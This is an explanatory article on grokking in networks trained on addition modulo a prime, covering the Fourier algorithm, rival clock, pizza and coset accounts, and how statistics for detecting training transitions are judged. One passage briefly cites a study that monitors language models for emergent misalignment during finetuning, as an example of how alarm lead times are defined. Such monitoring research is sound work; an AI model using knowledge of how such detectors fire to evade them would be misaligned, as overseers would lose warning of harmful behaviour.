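# Modular addition grokking as a test of training transition detectors

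## The task, the delayed generalization and what a detector must find

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early, answers unseen examples badly for a long time, and then starts to answer them correctly within a fairly small part of the training run. The effect shows up most cleanly on small tables of arithmetic, of which addition modulo a prime number is the most closely studied. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out how one network trained on this task adds. That network's training run is therefore a good place to test statistics meant to detect when a network moves from one way of solving a problem to another. Quite a few of these statistics now exist, and they do not all point to the same moment.

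### Addition modulo a prime

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by p. A 12-hour clock works this way, with p = 12. With the prime p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 9, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 5 + 4 = 2 (mod 7). The inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so the full addition table has p² entries, which is 49 for p = 7 and 12,769 for p = 113.

The experimenter draws some of the pairs in the table at random as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set. The network has to predict the sums modulo p for the test pairs. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5, or that the symbols are numbers at all.

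For each pair the network produces p scores, called logits, one for every possible answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by giving answer c, with logit z_c, the probability exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all answers j. The cross-entropy loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, and the loss for a set is the average over its pairs. Accuracy measures only how often the correct answer has the largest logit. With p = 113, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, while the finished network of Nanda and colleagues has a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss never reaches zero, so even at perfect accuracy the network can lower it further by making its logits larger. This is one reason the weights keep changing long after accuracy has levelled off.

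An epoch is one pass through the training set. In the runs that matter most here, each update uses the whole training set ("full batch"), so an epoch is one training step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Nearly all the measurements in later sections were made on a series of checkpoints after the run had ended.

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, though some papers, including that of Nanda and colleagues, plot the sum itself. Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero. In AdamW, the optimizer used in most of these experiments, this shrinkage is separate from the update that comes from the loss. At learning rate γ and decay parameter λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − γλ. For γ = 0.001 and λ = 1 the factor is 0.999, so a weight changed only by decay halves in about 700 steps. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace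 Crystallization in Grokking*, calculate that under these settings the initial weights have shrunk to 2% of their size by step 4,000. Any weights still large at step 8,000 are large because updates from the training loss keep rebuilding them.

### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) described and named the effect in *Grokking*, an OpenAI workshop paper. The fuller version (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), also titled *Grokking*, opens with a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that learns division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy is close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the held-out half improves very little until about step 100,000 and comes close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rises from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then begins to fall again.

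The group used no weight decay in that run and allowed a million steps, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. In most of their other experiments, they used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and stopped at 100,000 steps. Weight decay helped more than any other training variation they tried, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives.

The length of the delay also depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. For the task of composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the training and test curves tended to rise together, without a delay. So grokking occurs when the data are barely sufficient. It does not seem to be specific to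 arithmetic, since Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on algorithmic ones.

### The mainline run

Nanda and colleagues trained a smaller network than the OpenAI group had. Their mainline run uses p = 113 and a single-layer transformer. The input has three positions: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers (the "width" of the network). Four attention heads carry information from the first two positions to the third, and a block of 512 ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, processes the result. A last matrix converts the output at the equals sign into 113 logits. These sizes imply somewhat over 200,000 weights, more than enough to memorize a few thousand sums.

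The training set is 30% of all pairs, or about 3,830 sums. The other 8,900 or so form the test set. Training runs for 40,000 epochs of full-batch AdamW with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 1. Training accuracy quickly reaches 100%. Test accuracy stays low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbs to nearly 100%.

This behaviour depends on the settings. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization within 40,000 epochs when they trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, and immediate generalization when they trained on 60% or more. At p = 53, the network never generalized under the standard weight decay but did when they raised the decay to 5. At p = 401, where 30% of the pairs makes a much larger training set, it generalized immediately. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other suitable regularization.

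They speculate that memorizing requires larger weights with every additional training example, while a general rule requires weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay makes solutions with large weights hard to maintain, so it favours the rule once there are enough examples. This fits the results for different primes fairly well. It fits less well with the OpenAI run that grokked without weight decay, though Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in the optimizer may have acted as a hidden regularizer there. Mehendale and Chopra also report a simple non-transformer network, trained with a squared-error loss, that groks at almost the same time with or without weight decay. Weight decay is thus necessary in the mainline setting, which is the one that matters for what follows, but probably not in general.

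### What the loss curves hide

Three features make the run useful as a test. First, all 12,769 possible sums can be listed, so test accuracy is an exact count and sampling error doesn't blur the timing. Second, researchers know the trigonometric algorithm that the network ends up with, so they can look for its parts at earlier checkpoints. Third, for a long stretch of training between the early fit and the late jump, training loss is tiny and test accuracy is poor. An observer with only those two curves could not tell a network that was about to generalize from one that never would.

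Nanda and colleagues went back over the saved checkpoints and divided the run into memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400), circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) and cleanup (9,400 to 14,000). A statistic should detect at least one of the two boundaries between these phases to count as a transition detector. The first boundary is harder to detect because neither accuracy curve changes markedly there.

Success on this run may not carry over to other training runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, call grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely. But they add that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings apply to the training of large language models, where data volume, weight decay and the number of passes over the data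 all differ. They also point out that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, because researchers study the finished network, decide what to measure, and then measure it at earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures do not predict when the jump will come. A detector's failure on the mainline run would still be informative, because the conditions there are favourable.

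### Detectors and their errors

A detector consists of a statistic, which is a number computed from checkpoints, and a firing rule, which converts the curve of that number into a single time. For example, the weight norm is a statistic, and a detector based on it could fire at the first checkpoint where the norm is 20% below its peak. A curve with a visible bend is not a detector without such a rule, because two readers may place the bend a thousand epochs apart.

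A detector's performance can depend as much on its rule for raising an alarm as on the statistic it monitors, so it is hard to judge the statistic without specifying the rule. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, fit a simple linear model to the recent course of a network's outputs and use the fitting error as their statistic. Their chosen rule raises an alarm when the error exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. In 17 new runs, it detected four of the five that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps before test accuracy reached 99%, but gave false alarms in six of the twelve that did not. A looser rule, which needed only one reading above five times the baseline, detected all five but gave false alarms in eleven of the twelve. A stricter one, at twenty times the baseline, detected two and gave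 false alarms in three. On another group of seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run), the chosen rule rarely raised an alarm and detected no grokking.

A detector's offset is its firing time minus the boundary time. If the boundary is at epoch 9,400, a detector that fires at epoch 8,000 has an offset of −1,400 and leads, while one that fires at epoch 10,300 has an offset of +900 and lags. A detector misses a boundary if it does not fire for it, and gives a false alarm if it fires where there is no boundary. Many papers instead report "lead time", which has the opposite sign. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which studies harmful behaviour that emerges in language models during further training, defines lead time as the time of the event minus the time of the alarm, so early alarms are positive.

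A detector's offset depends on the phase boundary it is measured from. For example, a detector that fires at epoch 5,000 of the mainline run lags the end of memorization by 3,600 epochs and leads the start of cleanup by 4,400. Most studies instead use the test-accuracy jump, the time at which test accuracy crosses a threshold, but their thresholds differ. Mehendale and Chopra use 95%, and Wang and colleagues use 99%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), which uses a task of translating commands into sequences of actions, requires 98% in three consecutive evaluations.

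These differences matter because test accuracy rises gradually. Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 networks with the mainline architecture and optimizer on addition modulo 97, and 29 of them grokked. On average, test accuracy was already 16% three thousand steps before it reached 95%. The effective rank of one weight matrix (roughly, the number of independent directions that it uses) begins to drop sharply about 1,900 steps before accuracy reaches 95%, but in 28 of the 29 networks the drop begins after accuracy has first reached 10%. Whether the drop leads or lags the jump therefore depends on the accuracy threshold used to date the jump.

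The time of the jump also varies widely between runs. In the same 29 networks, it ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000, although every network had fitted its training data by step 250. Nanda and colleagues saw less variation in five runs of their own setup, where memorization ended near epoch 1,400 each time but the later boundaries moved. The boundary at epoch 9,400 is therefore specific to one run, and a detector that fires near it has to fire near the corresponding boundaries in other runs before the match is strong evidence that it works. With checkpoints every 250 steps, an offset of 100 steps cannot be distinguished from zero.

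False alarms are the hardest of these errors to see in the mainline run, because that run does grok. Any alarm before the jump can be counted as an early warning, however early it fires, and a detector that always fired at epoch 1 would have the longest lead. The fine-tuning study had the same ambiguity: all five of its false positives came in runs that later crossed the danger threshold, and it lists them as early warnings. The remedy is to include runs in which the transition never happens. Mehendale and Chopra have seven such runs, in which the network memorizes its training set but does not generalize within 25,000 steps. One of the signals they tested, a measure of how close the embedding comes to pure waves, fires before the jump in nearly every network that groks, but it also fires in all seven of these runs.

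## The Fourier algorithm and the evidence for it

The finished mainline network adds using waves, so it makes sense to look for waves in the embedding during training, even though that signal also fired in the seven runs that never generalized. Nanda and colleagues call the network's method the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and gets the answer from their sum. The run is a good test for detectors only if this description of the finished network is right, and later work has challenged parts of it.

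### How the algorithm adds

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be placed at equal distances around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/p. Adding b then means turning by a further 2πb/p, and turning past the starting point wraps the sum modulo p. This still works if each step from a to a + 1 moves k places instead of one, which puts a at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p. The frequency k is the number of times the points go around the circle as a runs through all p values. For p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions.

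The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for a few frequencies k, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and ReLU neurons multiply these values and combine the products through the angle-addition identities. For any two angles x and y, the cosine of x + y is cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and its sine is sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Setting x = w_k a and y = w_k b gives the network the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b).
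3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c).
4. The network adds these cosines over its frequencies to get the logit for c. The sum is largest at c = a + b (mod p), where every cosine equals 1.

Step 3 multiplies by cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c), which are fixed numbers that a matrix can store. Only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, and most of the later disagreement is about how the network does this multiplication.

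Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4°, which puts 3 at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. The embedding holds the cosine and sine of each angle: −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and 0.623 and −0.782 for 6. The identities give a cosine of (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782), about −0.22, and a sine of (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782), about 0.97. Those belong to the angle 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. Step 3 then scores each candidate answer:

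| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.901 | −0.223 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.623 | −0.901 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.377 higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. Frequencies 2 and 3 give the same margin, but different wrong answers come closest. When the network adds all three frequencies, each wrong answer's high score at one is offset by its lower scores at the other two, and the margin grows to 3.5.

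For p = 113 the points are much closer together, and a single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't help, because it only changes which wrong answers come close. Nanda and colleagues give the example of frequency 14, whose cosine is still 0.998 for an answer that is wrong by 8. Frequency 35 has a cosine of −0.990 there, so adding it rules out that answer. But both cosines are close to 1 for an answer that is wrong by 16, so the network needs a third frequency whose cosine is low there, such as 52.

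The mainline network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. If each had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the closest wrong one 2.59, a margin of 2.41. A single cosine would need an amplitude of roughly 10,000 to reach the network's final test loss, while five equally weighted cosines would need about 7 each. Weight decay penalizes the large weights that a single frequency would require.

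### Where the multiplication happens

An attention head is well suited to step 2 because its output contains products of terms in a and terms in b. The output is a weighted average of values computed from a and b, and the weights also depend on a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's weight on a is close to 0.5 plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. This formula explains 98–99% of the variation in the four heads' weights.

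Only two of the four heads multiply the two embeddings, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two heads both have attention patterns at frequency 42, but with opposite signs, and they pass on nearly identical information. Their products therefore cancel, leaving a sum of the two embeddings at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the network uses this pair to amplify embeddings that weight decay keeps small. Since no head produces the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, they must arise in the ReLU neurons.

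### Four lines of evidence

The main tool for testing this account is the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a weighted sum of 56 cosines and 56 sines, one pair per frequency. A list made of a few of these waves has only a few non-zero weights, while a list of arbitrary values needs nearly all of them. The logits for one candidate answer form a 113 × 113 table over a and b, and the two-dimensional transform rewrites that table as a sum of products, each multiplying one wave in a by one wave in b.

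Nanda and colleagues first looked for this kind of sparsity. The embedding matrix has substantial weight at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later layers use five of those. In the logits, just 20 of the 12,769 possible products are large. These are the four combinations of sine and cosine at each of the five key frequencies, the same terms as in the angle-addition identities. There is no reason to expect a lookup table of memorized sums to produce this pattern. But sparse spectra only show which frequencies the network uses, and more than one algorithm could use the same ones.

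The second line of evidence comes from the weights between the neurons and the logits. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the last two matrices together to get a single map from 512 neurons to 113 answers. This map could have 113 independent directions, but it is very nearly of rank 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each key frequency. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the map's norm. Projecting the neurons' activity onto these ten directions gives cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), as the algorithm requires, with 93–98% of the variance explained. In the cosine direction at frequency 14, for instance, the product of the two cosines has a coefficient of 44.6 and the product of the two sines has one of −43.6. The identity for the cosine of a sum requires these to be equal in size and opposite in sign, so the match is close.

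For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. Neurons that share a frequency also connect to the logits at that frequency. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14, for example, have output weights made up almost entirely of waves of frequency 14. The network therefore runs five fairly separate circuits and adds up their results.

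The last test was ablation, which means removing or replacing a part of the network and measuring the change in loss. These experiments carry the most weight because they show what the network depends on. The original test loss is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷:

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their quadratic formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
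| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key directions of neuron activity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions raises the network's loss above that of uniform guessing (about 4.7). That result alone is not very surprising, since Nanda and colleagues chose the directions for their size. Discarding everything except the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70%, which is more informative. The rest of the logits is, on balance, noise that makes the answers slightly worse.

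The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits, so the description is close but not exact. It is less accurate for some other networks. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the pairs, it used only two key frequencies, and cosines explained 63.9% of its logit variance. A network trained on 70% of the pairs used three frequencies, and cosines explained 99.0%. Networks trained with light dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used eight or nine frequencies, with 71–74% explained. Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that generalized under weight decay learned some variation of the algorithm, but these variations differ considerably in how well cosines describe them.

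The key frequencies cannot be predicted from the task. In the four other runs of the mainline setup, the networks used three or four each, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one run. Researchers find them by applying the Fourier transform to the trained network's output weights. For this task, researchers therefore know the type of solution in advance, but not the particular solution, including the number of circuits. Local learning coefficient estimates also depend on that number.

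### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can use circular embeddings to add in a second way. They call the Fourier multiplication algorithm the "clock" because it adds angles the way a clock hand does. The second algorithm, the "pizza", starts from the same embeddings but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

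The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, at

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)).

The combined embedding of a and b points at half the required angle, and when cos(w_k(a − b)/2) is negative, it is also flipped to the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, since a half-turn becomes a full turn. ReLU neurons can do this approximately because a pair of them gives an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit for c is then |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c)). All pairs with the same sum lie along one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle.

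With p = 7, the average of the points for 3 and 6 lies at 231.4°. Doubling that gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, which is the angle for the correct answer, 2. But the average is only 0.22 from the centre, so the margin over the nearest wrong answer shrinks from 0.377 to 0.084. A clock gives 3 + 6 the same margin as 1 + 1, which has the same answer, but here the margin for 1 + 1 stays at 0.377 because its two points coincide.

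Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on a − b to distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. They worked with p = 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, so that attention could not multiply anything. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the logit variance for each circle in isolation, and the clock formula explained about 75%. They also defined two measures. "Gradient symmetricity" is the similarity between the logits' sensitivity to the first embedding and to the second, and it should be near 100% for the pizza algorithm. It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with standard attention. "Distance irrelevance" is low when a − b largely determines the correct logit. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention.

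The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average falls near the centre. The constant-attention network compensated by using several circles. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, and the three main ones together gave 91.4%. Adding three companion circles, which place formerly opposite numbers close together, raised accuracy to 100%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks of width 128, the width of the mainline network, changed from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks changed at higher attention strengths. Some networks in between appeared to use a clock for some frequencies and a pizza for others. All of them had perfect accuracy, so the accuracy curve cannot be used to distinguish the two methods. Neither can sparse spectra, because both methods use the same embeddings.

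The mainline network's logits indicate that it is closer to the clock algorithm than to the pizza algorithm. If the logits had exactly the pizza form, plain cosines could explain at most 8/π² of their variance, about 81%. In the measured logits, plain cosines explain 95%.

Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' standard, and among networks with two to four layers only 6–12% did. Others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves. The standard is strict because it requires the four largest components of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so an embedding fails if one of them mixes two frequencies. Still, Zhong and colleagues left the networks that failed it largely unexplained, so researchers need to check which algorithm each new run has learned rather than assume it. Nanda and colleagues did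 check this for the mainline run.

### Other groups and a rival explanation

Addition modulo p is a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use the same method for all finite groups.

Their proposal relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. The network would embed a and b as matrices, multiply them, and multiply the result by the inverse of the matrix for c. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). For addition modulo p, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle w_k a, and the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a +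 b − c)). This is the logit formula of the Fourier algorithm, so each key frequency corresponds to one representation.

In a network trained on S5, Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the logit variance, and that keeping only those two reduced the test loss by 70%. Other networks learned different representations, in different numbers and in a different order. They take this as evidence for weak universality (networks learn solutions from one family) and against strong universality (all networks learn the same solution). This fits what Nanda and colleagues had found across seeds for modular addition.

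*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the S5 experiment with the same architecture but came to a different conclusion, that the network never multiplies matrices. Its explanation uses cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller set of elements that is itself a group, and its cosets are the shifted copies of it that together cover the whole group. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to position 5 form a coset. Stander and colleagues found neurons whose two inputs cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

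This matters for the mainline run because Chughtai and colleagues had used much the same four lines of evidence as Nanda and colleagues: matching logits, structured weights, interpretable neurons and ablations. The two explanations are hard to separate because a function that is constant on cosets can also be simple in the Fourier transform for groups. Good fits and clean ablations can thus establish what a network computes without settling how. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) have since proposed another circuit for such networks, supported by formal proofs, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*.

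The coset explanation does not carry over directly to addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, so every coset is either a single number or the whole group, and neither kind helps narrow down an answer.

### Attempts to unify the accounts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) avoids this obstacle by loosening the definition of a coset. Modulo 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, which form an exact coset. Modulo 113, no frequency does this, but a neuron of frequency 14 responds almost identically to 0, 8, 16 and 24. The paper calls such a set an approximate coset.

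They then compare the whole network to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5, it must be 11. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the sum over frequencies picks out the number where these sets overlap. On this view, clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention carry out the same general algorithm in different ways.

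The plan also accounts for the small number of key frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that m randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm over every wrong one, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead above a tenth of the top score. For a modulus of one million, twelve would do. In their experiments the number of learned frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. They could not explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all the available frequencies instead.

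This unification is abstract enough to count clocks and pizzas as the same algorithm without saying which of them a given network contains, so it makes the claim that the endpoint is known safer but weaker. McCracken and colleagues describe the input to a first-layer neuron as a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted quadratic formulas to neurons' outputs after the ReLU, which can create the products. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they appear to. Researchers took longer to work out exactly how the ReLU does this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had only confirmed the angle-doubling by running every input through the layer. It analyses the layer as a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons each supply one term of a sum that approximates an integral.

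In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same Montreal-based group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks are not different. They prove that if each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* with the same phase, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency form a filled disc, as in a pizza network. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring). Neither case can produce the bare circle that a clock requires. The group also downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had used as their example of a clock and found the disc there, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, with almost no difference between standard and constant attention. The group concludes that the clock is possible in theory but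 does not arise in practice.

Unlike the mainline network, theirs were trained on 90% of the pairs modulo 59, in small batches and with very little weight decay. Grokking doesn't normally occur with that much data.

The mainline network doesn't exactly fit either the clock or the pizza description. Its neurons receive frequencies 14, 41 and 42 essentially as plain sums, as in a pizza, while two attention heads multiply at frequencies 35 and 52, as in a clock. Yet even at 14, 41 and 42, the neurons' combined output matches plain cosines to 93–97%, well above the 81% that an exact pizza would allow. This dispute hardly affects restricted and excluded loss, because they use only the logits, where the evidence is strongest. It matters more for a detector designed to find a clock forming inside the attention layer, since the clock may only partly exist there.

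## Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Nanda and colleagues repeated their logit ablations on the saved checkpoints to follow the Fourier circuit through training. Restricted loss is a checkpoint's loss after they delete everything except the key frequencies from its logits. Excluded loss is its loss after they delete only the key frequencies. They call both "progress measures", which are quantities that change gradually ahead of a sudden change in performance. They identify the three phases from the curves of these two losses, the sparsity of the weights' Fourier spectrum, and the sum of squared weights.

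### Computing the two losses

The two procedures differ only in which terms they delete and which pairs they score. At each checkpoint:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the 113 logits for each. For every candidate answer c, this gives a 113 × 113 table L_c(a, b).
2. Take the 113 waves of the discrete Fourier transform, scale them to unit length and call them f_0 to f_112. For each product of a wave in a and a wave in b, compute the coefficient C_c(i, j), which is the sum of L_c(a, b) f_i(a) f_j(b) over all pairs.
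3. For restricted loss, keep the constant term and the 20 products at the key frequencies, and set the other 12,748 coefficients to zero. For excluded loss, set those 20 to zero and keep the other 12,749.
4. Invert the transform: multiply each surviving coefficient by its product of waves and add up the results to get a new logit table.
5. Apply the softmax and average the cross-entropy loss. For excluded loss, average over the training pairs only.

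Step 2 uses the logits for test pairs even for excluded loss, so the method works only on tasks small enough that every input can be listed.

Excluded loss is informative only on training pairs. A network that has memorized its training set has high test loss with or without the key frequencies. Its training loss is close to zero, and deleting the key frequencies barely changes that as long as the network answers from a lookup table. Once the network relies on the Fourier circuit for the training pairs, deleting the key frequencies makes its answers worse, and excluded loss rises above training loss.

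This interpretation requires memorization to contribute little at the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues expect a lookup table to be spread over the whole spectrum, and a calculation for an idealized table supports this. If a network raises the correct logit by a fixed amount for every training pair and leaves all other logits at zero, each answer's table contains about 34 spikes, and deleting the 20 key products lowers them by only about 3% on average. Real memorization may be less evenly spread. Chughtai and colleagues, who use similar measures on other mathematical groups, explicitly assume that the memorizing algorithm has no privileged subspace in the neurons' activity.

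The losses also depend on which terms are counted as part of the circuit. At each frequency, the angle-addition identities use two combinations of the four products, the cosine and the sine of w_k(a + b). The other two combinations are waves in a − b. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, reanalysed the saved mainline network and kept only the waves in a + b, which reduced the loss over all pairs from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. When Nanda and colleagues kept all the key-frequency terms, the test loss fell only to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The discarded part is noise in both versions, but a threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the other.

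Computing either loss requires knowing the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids this by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. They report that its curves look broadly similar. The variant probably rises less, though. When Balcells removed the contribution of one frequency's neurons at a time from the finished network, the loss rose only to between 0.0002 (for frequency 14) and 0.024 (for frequency 52), presumably because the other four frequencies still give the right answer for nearly every pair.

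### A worked example of the lag

If a circuit raises the correct answer's logit above each of the 112 wrong answers' logits by a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−m)). A margin of 3 gives a loss of 1.88, and a margin of 8 gives 0.037.

Suppose the circuit has a margin of 8, but leftover memorization raises one wrong logit by 10. That logit is then 2 higher than the correct one, and the loss becomes ln(1 + 111e^(−8) + e²), which is 2.13. The circuit is nearly complete, yet the network gets the pair wrong, and its loss is almost 60 times what the circuit alone would give.

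The same arithmetic can describe the whole shift from memorization to the circuit. In each row of this table, the memorized part and the circuit together give training pairs a margin of 18. The circuit contributes the same margin on test pairs, but the memorized part adds its full amount to one wrong answer.

| Memorized part | Circuit margin | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
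|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.73 | 18.0 |
| 15 | 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.88 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0051 | 0.037 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.88 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.73 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Training loss stays constant throughout, so it doesn't show that anything is changing. Restricted loss has fallen by more than 99% by the third row, where the network still gets every test pair wrong. Between the third and fourth rows, test loss falls by a factor of about 50,000, although the memorized part shrinks only from 10 to 3. A sudden drop in test loss therefore doesn't require a sudden change inside the network. In a real network, leftover memorization probably disturbs many wrong logits by different amounts, which would spread the drop over more of the run.

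In this example, the firing rule also strongly affects when a detector based on excluded loss fires. By the third row, excluded loss is about 3,000 times the training loss, which would be obvious on a logarithmic axis, but it is still only 0.005, which would look like zero on a linear axis. A rule that fires when excluded loss reaches ten times the training loss would fire by the second row, while one that requires an excluded loss of 1 would fire only between the third and fourth rows, at about the same time as the test loss drops.

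A measure based on logits avoids some of this. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) assumes that the network contains only two important families of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Since nobody can measure the weight of each family directly, the paper uses the logit that each one gives to the correct class. In the example above, this logit would rise from 0 to 18 for the generalizing circuit and fall from 18 to 0 for the memorized part, and neither curve would look flat merely because the loss had saturated.

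### The Gini coefficient and the sum of squared weights

The other two curves are computed from the weights. The first is the sum of squared weights, which Nanda and colleagues track because weight decay should reduce it once the training loss is near zero. The second is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which they use to track how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies.

They compute it for two matrices. For the embedding matrix, they apply the Fourier transform across the input symbols and take the norm of each wave's coefficients over the 128 embedding dimensions. For the map from neurons to logits, they apply it across the 113 answers and take the norm over the 512 neurons. Each matrix is thus reduced to a list of norms that records how strongly it uses each wave. If the N norms in ascending order are x_1 to x_N and their sum is S, the Gini coefficient is

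G = 1 − (2/S) × Σ x_i (N − i + ½)/N.

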